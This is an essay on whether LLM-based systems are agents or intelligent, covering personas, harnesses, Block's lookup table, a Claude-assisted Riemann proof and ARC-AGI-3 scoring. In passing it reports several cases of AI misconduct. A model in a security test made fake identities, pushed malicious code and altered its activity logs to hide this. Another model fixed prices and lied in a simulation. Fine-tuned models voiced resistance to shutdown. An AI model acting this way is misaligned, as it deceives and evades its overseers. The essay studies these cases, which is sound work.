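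The computer chips that run the model are no better as candidates for the agent. Successive parts of one conversation may run on chips in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may process many conversations in parallel.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix means that the system only has to behave as if it had beliefs and desires, which leaves open whether they are real. He thinks a quasi-agent is a virtual thing that belongs to a conversation and its memory. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains this with his example of an online shopping cart. The cart is real and your books stay in it, even though machines around the world may each do part of the work of keeping it.

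In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that this account concentrates on mechanics and leaves out experience, which he finds more interesting. That may be a fair complaint about an account of minds, but it matters less for agency, since we can study whether something acts for goals without knowing whether it feels anything.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that any lasting speaker exists even within one conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he thinks only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next, which is too little to make a continuing individual. They reply that much more passes between the steps. An LLM stores intermediate results as it processes each token, and looks up the relevant ones when it processes later tokens. Llama 3 70B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones, has 80 layers with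 8 sets of stored results in each. After 100 tokens, its next prediction can therefore draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier steps, each carrying 128 numbers.

Some of what these links carry resembles a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", an internal representation of "rabbit" became active before the model wrote the first word of the line. This representation then influenced the choice of each word until the line ended with "rabbit".

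This only partly answers Birch. Servers often discard the stored results and rebuild them from the transcript, and Beckmann and Butlin accept that the same weights then reproduce almost exactly the same states, including the plan to end with "rabbit". So the transcript and the weights together determine nearly everything that the links carry. The reply does show that a running conversation, unlike a stored transcript, can contain a plan that affects what comes next.

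A conversation can also switch models halfway, for example when software passes a hard question to a stronger one. Chalmers counts the whole thread as one individual. Beckmann and Butlin think a new mind takes over, because the new model can't use the old one's stored results and has to reread the transcript. The new model might then finish the rhyme differently. Keeling and Street (2026), who also reply to Birch, defend the possibility that a character continues through a conversation even when several LLM instances produce it.

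Whether the same agent continues when one model replaces another mid-conversation may depend on whether its plan has to carry over or only its goal. The switch can destroy the plan without affecting the goal. If a user has asked for the cheapest train to Leeds, the request is still in the transcript, so the second model can keep looking.

The source of a conversation's goals is fairly clear. Beckmann and Butlin describe a proposal by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman that each instance wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to achieve any goals given in its prompt. This predicts most conversations well, but it fails when the speaker's character changes partway through.

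### Characters and the models that play them

In 2022 a pseudonymous writer called janus proposed that a pretrained LLM is a simulator, and in 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues similarly described chatbots as playing roles. As Beckmann and Butlin summarise this view, the model can produce a physician, a Shakespearean villain or a paranoid conspiracy theorist without being any of them. The characters have goals, at least within the text, but they come and go too quickly to make satisfying individuals, and the simulator that outlasts them has no character. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica* (2024), Shanahan asks whether it could ever make sense to speak of such systems in terms of consciousness, given that their behaviour can look like "merely" role play.

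An LLM can represent a character's ambition without sharing it, like an actor reading a swindler's lines. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) keep this distinction between the model and its characters but think that one character matters far more than the rest. They argue that pretraining teaches an LLM to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mainly talk to.

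As evidence, Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained LLMs to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. The models also began to express a wish to harm people. When the requests in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, the models did not become malicious in this general way. Marks and colleagues explain that training on an answer strengthens the kind of character that would give it. Someone who secretly plants security holes probably means harm, while someone who writes them on request is only being helpful.

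Researchers can also change the character directly. In work that Beckmann and Butlin describe, a team had three open models play 275 roles and compared the models' internal activity. The activity varied mainly with how close the role was to the usual assistant, with roles such as teacher and librarian at one end and ghosts and demons at the other. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives examples of pushing a model away from the assistant end. Llama 3.3 70B, playing an engineer, normally said it was both a large language model and an engineer. After the push, it said, "No, I am not a large language model."

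Beckmann and Butlin tested how a persona persists, using a conversation that gradually leads the model Qwen 3 32B to present itself as conscious. Without changing the text, they shifted the stored results for the model's earlier replies by about 15% towards the assistant persona. They asked each version ten times who it was. The original version called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited version called itself a language model every time. This was a small test on one model, but it suggests that a persona persists partly because the model draws on its stored results from earlier replies in that persona.

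These results lead Beckmann and Butlin to add two candidates besides the whole conversation. One is a stretch of a conversation in which a single persona is active. The other is the machinery in a model that produces a given persona wherever it appears. The choice greatly affects how many individuals there are. Suppose that 990 of the company's thousand conversations stay with the helpful assistant, and ten drift halfway through to the character that claims to be conscious. There are then 1,000 individuals if we count conversations, 1,010 if we count stretches, and two if we count personas across the whole model.

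The tutor, the pirate and the invoice chaser needn't add to the last number, because Beckmann and Butlin regard many roles as a shallow layer over a persona. They cite evidence that an LLM can play a historical figure convincingly while its internal representations of what is true stay largely the same. A helpful assistant playing Voldemort also still refuses harmful requests, but an LLM that researchers have pushed more deeply into the role does not.

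Assigned personas do show in the text. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, trained to identify which of 43 personas an agent had from its words, was right 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% by chance. It did far better than chance for every underlying model. This is weak evidence that the agents had their personas' goals, because a classifier can recognise a persona by its vocabulary.

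A new persona also may not make a new individual. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and difficult after an iron rod went through his brain. The usual view is that he was the same man with a changed character, although people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". Beckmann and Butlin admit that a new persona, like Gage, keeps access to what came before. Their model-wide candidate has the opposite problem, since two conversations with the same persona share no memories.

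The persona, though, is often the most useful of these candidates for predicting behaviour. Beckmann and Butlin report that researchers found an internal signal for how much a model prefers a task. The signal for writing a phishing email is weak in the default assistant but strong in an "evil" persona. If anything in an LLM has lasting preferences, the persona is a better candidate than the weights, because the same weights support both sets of preferences.

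### The model with its harness

Most of these accounts are about conversations, but an LLM with a harness can work on one job for months. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, compare a bare LLM to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and so relies on notes and photographs to pursue his goals. A harness gives an LLM similar records. *Six misconceptions about large language models* distinguishes three places where such a system holds information: the weights, the current prompt, and outside stores such as logs and documents. The outside stores can outlast both the conversation and the model.

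Suppose an agent manages a small online shop. It keeps its accounts, supplier list and unfinished jobs in files, and starts a new conversation every morning. In June the owner replaces the model with a better one from another company. The next morning the agent reads its files and keeps following up on the same late delivery. The weights, the conversation and probably the persona have changed, but the records and the job have not. It seems natural to say that the same agent is still running the shop, much as a firm can remain the same firm with new staff.

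The whole system is also the clearest candidate for something that acts, since it can order stock, change prices and drop a supplier. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a theory on which a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. One challenge to applying this theory to LLMs is that a plain chatbot can do so little, but this challenge is much weaker now that LLMs use tools.

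*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that "language agents" have beliefs and desires according to every viable theory that defines these states either by what a system is disposed to do or by how well they explain its behaviour. But on many of these theories, simpler systems that produce no language also have beliefs and desires, so the criteria are fairly easy to meet. Anyone who thinks that desire requires pleasure, and that machines can't feel any, will reject the conclusion.

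### Conditions that a chatbot fails

The shop agent easily meets the textbook definition of an agent, and so does a chatbot. Barandiaran and Almendros start from a stricter idea, that an agent does something by itself according to its own goals or norms, and they set three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system must produce or at least sustain itself, and so mark itself off from its surroundings.
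- **Normativity:** its norms must come from what it needs in order to keep going.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** it must be the source of its interactions with the world.

A bacterium meets all three conditions, because it builds itself, needs sugar to survive and swims towards it. A hospital patient may benefit just as much from a nurse's care, but the nurse is the one who acts. The conditions can also apply beyond metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros think a person's habits can sustain themselves too, as when somebody writes philosophy because she sees herself as a philosopher, and remains one by writing it.

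They conclude that LLMs fail the first two conditions and partly meet the third. People build and maintain the model, its training objective comes from outside, and it produces output only when prompted. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". They hold that it has no purposes of its own, and that its answers have the structure of purposeful speech because people with purposes wrote its training text. They also say it is hard to tell what "the system" in GPT is, since it could be the input text, the network or the hardware.

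Tools and long tasks have changed the case most on the third condition. Barandiaran and Almendros already accepted that a harness moves some of the initiative to the LLM, but they doubted such agents were reliable. Small errors can ruin a long task. For example, an agent that follows a cake recipe with 98% accuracy may still add eggshells and put the mixture in the fridge.

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* describes a more recent case, which Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of some software, created several fake identities and tried to persuade one of them to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. People set the goal, but these steps are hard to describe as a passive response to a prompt.

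Neither of the other two conditions has changed as much. The shop agent's work doesn't maintain its weights or its servers. An agent that had to earn money for its own computing would come closer, because its survival would depend on what it did. A persona faintly resembles a self-sustaining habit, since in Beckmann and Butlin's experiment it continued partly through its own past activity. They also report that models fine-tuned to claim consciousness later expressed resistance to shutdown and to changes of persona, but a model can express that resistance without having to act in order to continue.

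Barandiaran and Almendros's verdict still looks right on individuality and normativity, for anyone who accepts those conditions. But they explicitly limit it to *autonomous* agency, which leaves open whether LLMs are agents in a weaker sense, like an employee who needs nothing for herself and would stop work if nobody paid her.

### History, caring and the law

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set conditions that require neither life nor consciousness. They keep van Lier's earlier requirement that things be up to an agent, within limits. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. What an agent does must always depend on its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can act) and its surroundings. Its actions and goals must affect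 these in turn.

Barandiaran and Almendros treat a bacterium as a standard example of an agent, but van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think it falls short of agency because a single-celled organism's reactions depend on its kind rather than its individual experience. By their standard, an LLM-based system that learned from its own past could do better than a bacterium.

In 2024 they concluded that LLMs were not agents yet. They suggested combining two recent designs: the simulated characters of Joon Sung Park and colleagues, which keep records of their experiences, and Coscientist, which plans and carries out chemistry experiments. Today's long-running agents have similar features. The shop agent consults its records, writes new tools when it needs them, and changes its situation through its actions. The weights can't meet the condition about history by themselves, because they stay the same whatever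 happens in the shop. The system with its harness comes much closer, but its goals are a weak point. If a year of experience changes how it serves the owner's aims but could never change those aims, its history influences only its sub-goals.

Tom Cochrane requires more than this. He accepts that AI agents form sub-goals but denies that they have goals of their own. In an article for Information Age, he extends this into an argument about minds, starting from the philosopher Franz Brentano's idea that mental states are always about something. Cochrane adds that perceiving or thinking about a thing is a task we do for a goal. So he holds that whether AI systems have minds depends on whether they have their own goals, which must not depend on a human. In his view, a real agent has goals because it cares about things, as a hungry person cares about lunch, and living things come to care because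 they must keep themselves alive.

When he wrote this in November 2026, he mentioned AI agents that had hacked start-ups and solved famous mathematical problems, so better performance alone would not change his answer. His argument also applies to every candidate for the agent, since people train the weights, shape the persona and assign the shop agent its job.

The insecure-code experiments are harder for Cochrane to explain. The researchers trained a model to write insecure code and got a persona that expressed a wish to harm people, a goal nobody had given it. Cochrane could reply that the persona was only producing the kind of thing malicious characters say, and cared about nothing. That may well be true, but then his account depends much more on whether a system cares about anything than on who set its goals. Parents shape many of their children's aims, and we still think of those aims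 as the children's own.

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. It treats three as conventional, including the legal agency of corporations, which can own property, sign contracts and sue. Three others are contested, such as the moral responsibility of a whole nation. The remaining two, the moral and the legal agency of an individual non-human, are controversial, and an AI system would belong in these categories.

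It considers moral agency unlikely for any current AI but takes legal agency more seriously, as a possible addition to the responsibility of developers and owners. The distinction is useful because a court can hold a company to a contract without deciding whether companies have minds. But the typology doesn't specify what would count as the individual agent. A company can be identified by its registered name and bank account, whereas a court that wanted to hold the invoice chaser responsible could pick the weights, which also run the tutor and the pirate, or a conversation that has already ended. The configured system, with its records and assigned job, would be much easier to register.

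### Ability in one place and goals in another

Marks and colleagues usefully separate a character's goals from the ability behind them. A character in a story may say that water boils at 50°C because the author wanted the character to be wrong, or because the author didn't know any better. Similarly, the Assistant's character explains what an AI assistant is trying to do, while the underlying LLM's ability limits how well it can do it. Marks and colleagues think that many of an assistant's odd mistakes, such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry", come from these limits.

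In fiction, the author often supplies the intelligence and the character has the goals. Arthur Conan Doyle had to work out Sherlock Holmes's deductions, but only Holmes wanted to catch Moriarty. An LLM's character differs mainly in that it can affect the world outside the story. For example, when the Assistant decides to delete a file, the software that carries out the model's commands deletes it.

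The division may not be complete, however. Marks and colleagues leave open whether an LLM has goals apart from any persona. On one view, the LLM is an alien intelligence that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. On another, it is more like an operating system, and only the characters running on it have goals. In a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs. Either a ruthless Assistant or an LLM with its own goals would explain this behaviour.

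Beckmann and Butlin note that if developers managed to train away every persona except the helpful assistant, each model would have only one character. The model itself would then have both the ability and the goals, so it would again be a reasonable candidate for the agent.

For now, someone who asks whether the invoice chaser is an intelligent agent may be combining facts about two different things. Its skill at algebra comes from weights that it shares with the tutor and the pirate. Its persistence with late payers depends on its instructions, its persona and a harness that restarts it every morning. We could attribute both to the whole system, just as we attribute to a person both her brain's abilities and her plans. This works well enough while the parts stay together. But unlike a person's brain, the weights can be shared with other characters, or replaced with better ones while the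 list of debtors stays the same.

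## Does intelligent output show that the system producing it is intelligent?

A recording of a good lecture is full of intelligent remarks, but we credit them to the lecturer and not to the recorder. We can tell the two apart by asking a question, which the recording can't answer. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that even something able to answer every question sensibly need not have intelligence of its own. His example was a recording that can answer questions.

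### A recording that answers back

Block started from the Turing test, in which a machine tries to persuade a judge that it is human by exchanging typed messages. But judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning a stock question about them. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore considered a stronger definition that needs no judge, in which conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else.

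Block then described a machine that meets the definition. Suppose a conversation lasts an hour, and the two sides take turns typing one sentence each. English has a finite number of words and people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which the second speaker always makes sense, and records the list on tape. To keep the replies convincing, the programmers might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

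When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up.

The machine replies sensibly to whatever the judge types, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it exhibits is its programmers'. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun in advance as a reply to that exact conversation. A two-way radio also passes on somebody else's intelligence, but it needs a person at the other end to hear the question, whereas Block's machine could keep replying after all its programmers had died.

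He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. We already judge people this way. In another of his examples, Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but only by using each one's moves against the other. Once we know his method, his games are no evidence that he is clever.

Block accepts that a machine could have intelligence of its own, not just its makers'. If engineers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems, he says, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own although our parents had a lot to do with it. The machine also wouldn't have to work as people do, since Martians with quite different mental processes could be as intelligent as we are. He thinks the tape machine lacks a certain "richness" in how it handles information, but he admits that he can't say exactly what this richness is.

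### Why the size of the table doesn't matter, and why it does

Nobody could build the machine. Block uses an old estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of these also make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, so the number of conversations is:

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

Block also describes a smaller version that stores just one reply to each thing the judge might say next. The number of conversations then depends only on the judge's 50 sentences, but it is still 10⁷⁵⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

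This doesn't rescue the definition, because a definition has to hold in imaginary cases too. If somebody defined an honest person as one whom nobody ever catches lying, the definition would be wrong because a perfect liar would meet it, even if nobody can actually lie that well. Block's opponents could instead add a condition. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to prevent the number of possibilities from exploding, so perhaps a system is intelligent only if it replies sensibly without such a vast store. Block answers that this concedes his main point, since the new condition concerns how the system produces its replies.

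In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to Chen's group's definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all human cognitive tasks. He argues that a large enough look-up table could do every such task that needs only a keyboard, and nobody would call it intelligent. Chen's group point out that we don't look inside other people's heads before crediting them with intelligence. Maudlin replies that we do know they have human brains, and often that they aren't cheating with a phone. In a grocery store we can tell real fruit at a glance, but a glance would no longer be enough if we knew that people had worked hard to make convincing fakes. He regards the inference from behaviour to intelligence as an inference to the best explanation, which should take account of everything we know about the system.

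That seems right as a principle, but it supports his conclusion less than he thinks. We know LLMs can't be tables of this kind. A model with a trillion (10¹²) weights has one weight for every thousand of Block's 10¹⁵ sensible sentences, so it couldn't store a separate reply even to the judge's first remark. It has to use the same means to handle many different remarks. Weizenbaum's program did that too, but badly. If a model does it well, and also solves problems that nobody had thought of when it was trained, it must have learned something about how those problems work.

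Maudlin answers the point about size by saying that once we accept that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, it is an open question how large the system must be. He takes LLMs as proof that it needn't be larger than the visible universe. But they prove this only if they are unintelligent, which is what he was trying to show. The table is an impossibly large unintelligent system, so it gives us no reason to expect a small one.

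Block also describes a smaller machine, a computer that simulates you by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It doesn't need more storage for a longer conversation, because it solves the same equations repeatedly. Block thinks it would not be intelligent, because while you do philosophy, it only calculates particle paths in order to mimic you. This example is much less convincing than the tape machine, and Block himself presents his view only as an opinion that would need some discussion. If the simulation made a new pun, no programmer would have thought of it first, so the reason for comparing the tape machine to a toaster wouldn't apply.

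A compact system that copes with new problems can't owe each answer to somebody who worked it out in advance. That doesn't make it intelligent, since a pocket calculator is compact and can do sums that nobody has done before. We have to look at how the system gets its answers. Maudlin would credit a system with intelligence only if it works in a way "appropriately similar" to ours, but he admits that we don't understand how we do it, which makes the comparison hard. He would more readily credit a silicon-based alien, because it had presumably evolved somewhat as we did. Evolution would be indirect evidence about what happens inside the alien. Researchers can look inside an LLM, and some of what they have found, such as the plan to end a line with "rabbit", looks more like thinking ahead than like looking something up.

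### Does knowing the mechanism explain the intelligence away?

In *AI and the human mind*, a short reply to Chen's group published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) treats the way LLMs work as a reason to doubt that they are intelligent. Vannacci argues that Chen's group compare people and LLMs as if both were black boxes, when only the human mind is one. We formed the concept of intelligence by observing people, whose minds we don't fully understand. Engineers built LLMs, however, and know the principle behind them, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci thinks this principle explains what LLMs do without reference to understanding or intelligence. On this view, to establish that a machine was intelligent, we would need evidence that its known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour.

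No computer could provide that evidence, because everything a computer does follows from its circuits, program and data. Even a computer as intelligent as Einstein would fail the test. Vannacci says he doesn't rule out artificial general intelligence in principle, but his test seems to rule it out for any machine whose workings we know. Oddly, the test also makes our judgment that humans are intelligent depend on not knowing how their brains work. If neuroscientists one day explain exactly how a child learns long division, nobody will conclude that the child never understood it.

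Token prediction also explains less than Vannacci suggests. It describes what developers trained the network to do, much as "leaving descendants" describes what natural selection favoured in our ancestors. Neither phrase explains how a particular network or brain solves an equation, so we can't tell from the name of the training objective whether the mechanism involves reasoning.

Maudlin and Vannacci are right, however, that the same answer can be weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from an LLM than when it comes from a student in an exam room. Developers train LLMs on an enormous amount of human writing, so it is always possible that somebody else worked out a good answer and the model is repeating it. We can usually rule this out for the student. How much weaker the evidence is depends on how likely it is that the training text contained something similar.

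Edward Feser distinguishes having intelligence from finding out about it. On this view, behaviour may be our best evidence of intelligence without being what intelligence consists in, just as a rash may be a doctor's best evidence of measles. Block's machine, for example, behaves intelligently without being intelligent. Chen's group could accept all of this, since their remark about not looking inside people's heads is about evidence. The distinction means that intelligent behaviour doesn't amount to intelligence by definition, but it leaves open whether something other than intelligence better explains the behaviour of LLMs.

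### The intelligence of everyone who wrote something down

A rival explanation is that the intelligence in the output comes from the people whose writing the models learned from. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that LLMs are a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, which lets people use what many others have learned. A library can make a town much better informed without being intelligent itself.

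Libraries only store what people put in them, so the library comparison alone would make the view too much like Block's tape. Farrell and Shalizi had earlier compared language models to markets and bureaucracies, which *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) lists among several popular metaphors. The market comparison is more helpful here because markets combine what people know. When the price of wheat jumps, a baker learns something about a drought from thousands of farmers and traders he has never met. None of them set the price or meant to tell him anything. A market can therefore produce new and useful information without thinking, and an LLM might do the same with text.

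This fits a lot of what people use LLMs for. Advice on pruning an apple tree probably owes far more to generations of gardeners than to any thinking the model does on the spot. But a person who learned all she knows about apple trees from books doesn't lack intelligence for that reason. Nearly everything an educated person knows came from others. We judge her intelligence by what she can do with it, especially when the books don't cover her problem. (Chollet's distinction between skill and the ability to acquire new skills makes a similar point.)

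Some results would count against the cultural view, at least if it means that LLMs have no intelligence of their own. Researchers could train a model only on text written before some discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. They could invent a game unlike any existing one and see whether a model improves with practice. Or a model could solve a problem that had defeated everyone whose work it had read. In each case we would also need to know how much help the model had. We credit scholars for discoveries they make using libraries because they finish the arguments themselves.

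### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the hypothesis places all of the function's zeros, apart from some "trivial" ones, on a single line. This gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

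Nobody had a proof before, so nobody could have recorded one on a tape. But Alpöge, earlier mathematicians and proof-checking software each helped Claude in a different way.

The best evidence about Alpöge's part is his own announcement, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Alpöge writes that he set himself and Claude on the way to combining two quite different ideas from a "toy setting", a simpler problem where both ideas already appeared. He then guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) quotes sentences that Mowshowitz leaves out, in which Alpöge says that as a student he secretly planned to work on the hypothesis decades later, and so tried to become familiar with every tool he might one day recognise in it. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes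 the method as "judicious and patient prompting", which is accurate but omits the years Alpöge spent learning what to prompt for.

From there, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He gives one example for other mathematicians. The new argument builds on one by Stepanov, who proved a similar statement for a different kind of mathematical object using polynomials that equal zero several times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition, called multiplicity, so the proof imitates it with a chain of operations known as theta lifts. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X, so a sum of length one million would need a chain of length one thousand. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments. Maier reports that Alpöge also credited Claude with the idea of the chain. But in the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge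 writes that ideas from the toy setting "led us" to look at such chains, and he credits Claude by name only with the length.

Claude must also have written nearly all of the proof, which consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, 45 days before the release, and writing the proof in that time would have meant averaging almost 380,000 lines a day. According to Maier, Alpöge says openly that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and that a prose version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages. This affects how much credit he can take for the proof, because he can't have thought of arguments he has yet to learn. Jones, by comparison, could at least see every chess move he copied.

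The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem Alpöge and Claude proved is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as defined in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. They also ran the proof through several checking programs, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that in his own tests all 175,187 files compiled and the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran these tests with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but the verdict came from the checking programs, not from Claude's judgement.

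Lean made it certain that the proof was correct. It may also have helped during the work by rejecting faulty steps, but it didn't supply the ideas. Lean checks a proof the same way wherever it comes from, so it would have accepted the same 17 million lines if they had happened to be on Block's tape. Its checks therefore establish that the output is correct, but not whether the system that produced it is intelligent.

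Earlier mathematicians contributed a great deal to the proof. Besides Stepanov's argument, Maier mentions ingredients from across number theory, and Rubinstein's draft guide lists the published results the proof uses. Some of this literature is very recent and owes a lot to AI. The first entry in Alpöge's timeline is a result related to Stepanov's method that OpenAI announced on 6 October, the same day it released hundreds of manuscripts solving open problems. A defender of the cultural view who wants to credit Claude's sources would also have to credit some other AI systems.

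### How far the credit goes

It's hard to explain Claude's √X as a repetition of something already written, because the argument it was used in didn't exist before. It might still be a combination of what other people knew, as the price of wheat is, but the combining was the difficult part. Among the many ways to put Stepanov's idea together with the rest of number theory, Claude helped to find one that works, on a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. Being able to do that is a large part of what we mean by mathematical intelligence. If a graduate student had done Claude's share, nobody would say she had only passed on the intelligence of the people whose work she had read.

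Maudlin could reply that the student has a human brain. That makes it easier to infer that she is intelligent, but the best explanation of Claude's proof can no longer be that it looked up the answer. If a supposedly fake apple were crisp and sweet, and its seeds grew into apple trees, we would start to doubt that it was fake. The proof seems to be strong evidence that Claude possesses mathematical intelligence and doesn't merely exhibit other people's. Farrell and his colleagues could still be right about what LLMs mostly do for the people who use them.

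The proof is correct regardless of Alpöge's account, but the division of credit depends on that account, and he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. He made his announcement the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Maier reports that Alpöge calls the cynical interpretation of this false. A full record of his exchanges with Claude would be better evidence than his recollections, even if they are honest.

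The length of the proof also suggests that Claude's abilities are an unusual mixture. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version in about 76,000 lines, less than one two-hundredth of the original. So the first proof was very roundabout, and Claude may have got through by persistence where a person would have needed a neater idea. Maier wrote on 22 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. If understanding a proof means being able to explain it briefly, the 250,000-page draft is some evidence that Claude didn't understand it, although Claude also helped with the short version.

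The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also doesn't show how broad Claude's intelligence is. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for the proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. If so, a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle with practical tasks such as planning a wedding.

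We learn even less about agency. Claude worked towards a proof and found one, so it was pursuing a goal in the thin sense, as a coding agent does when it repairs a program. Nothing that Mowshowitz or Borretti quotes suggests that it would have taken up the problem unasked. We could learn more from a record of the work that showed who made decisions such as abandoning a failing approach, and how long Claude worked without a message from Alpöge. If Claude made most of those decisions, it was planning on a scale that few people attempt, but towards a goal that Alpöge had set himself as a student, before Claude existed.

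## Do tests measure the model or the agent built around it?

Alpöge's share of the proof is hard to separate from Claude's, partly because nobody fixed the conditions of their work in advance. Benchmark scores can also be hard to attribute, even though a benchmark does fix its conditions. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one harness and 99.9% on the same games with another. The weights were the same both times, so it isn't obvious which score, if either, measures the model.

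### Games without instructions

The games come from ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's ARC puzzles. In the older puzzles, the test-taker used a few pairs of coloured grids to work out the rule that turned one into the other. The new puzzles are interactive games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 of them, all made by the foundation's own studio. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a cell, and nothing happens until the player acts. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers also left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, as in the older puzzles, so that learned knowledge wouldn't help.

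A model gets one instruction at the start of its prompt: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It then has to work out what counts as winning. The foundation calls this "goal-setting" and considers it a cornerstone of autonomy, but in Cochrane's terms the model is only finding sub-goals for an aim that somebody else supplied.

To set a human standard, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation says in this sense that humans can solve 100% of the games, which doesn't mean that any one person could solve them all. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

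The scoring rewards economy. For each level, the foundation ranked the people who finished it by how many actions they took, and used roughly the middle one as the baseline. If h is that person's number of actions and a is the AI's, then:

Level score = (h / a)²

An AI that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and the extra credit for beating the baseline is capped. Only actions in the game count, so thinking at length before each one doesn't lower the score. A low total can mean either that a system never got past the early levels or that it solved many levels inefficiently.

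### What happens to the model's reasoning between moves

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records from these two newer models, which had done no better. They often noticed what a key did without understanding its purpose, or mistook a new game for an old one such as Tetris or Breakout. Sometimes they won a level despite misunderstanding the game. In one case, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level depended on the real rule, and the model never recovered. ARC Prize treated these mistakes as evidence about the models.

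OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the models' low scores to the harness. Current models write out private reasoning before they reply, and ARC Prize's standard harness deleted that reasoning after every move. The model could still see its earlier moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

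OpenAI reran its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games with two settings changed. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarised a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output, because it no longer had to interpret the game again at every turn. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex.

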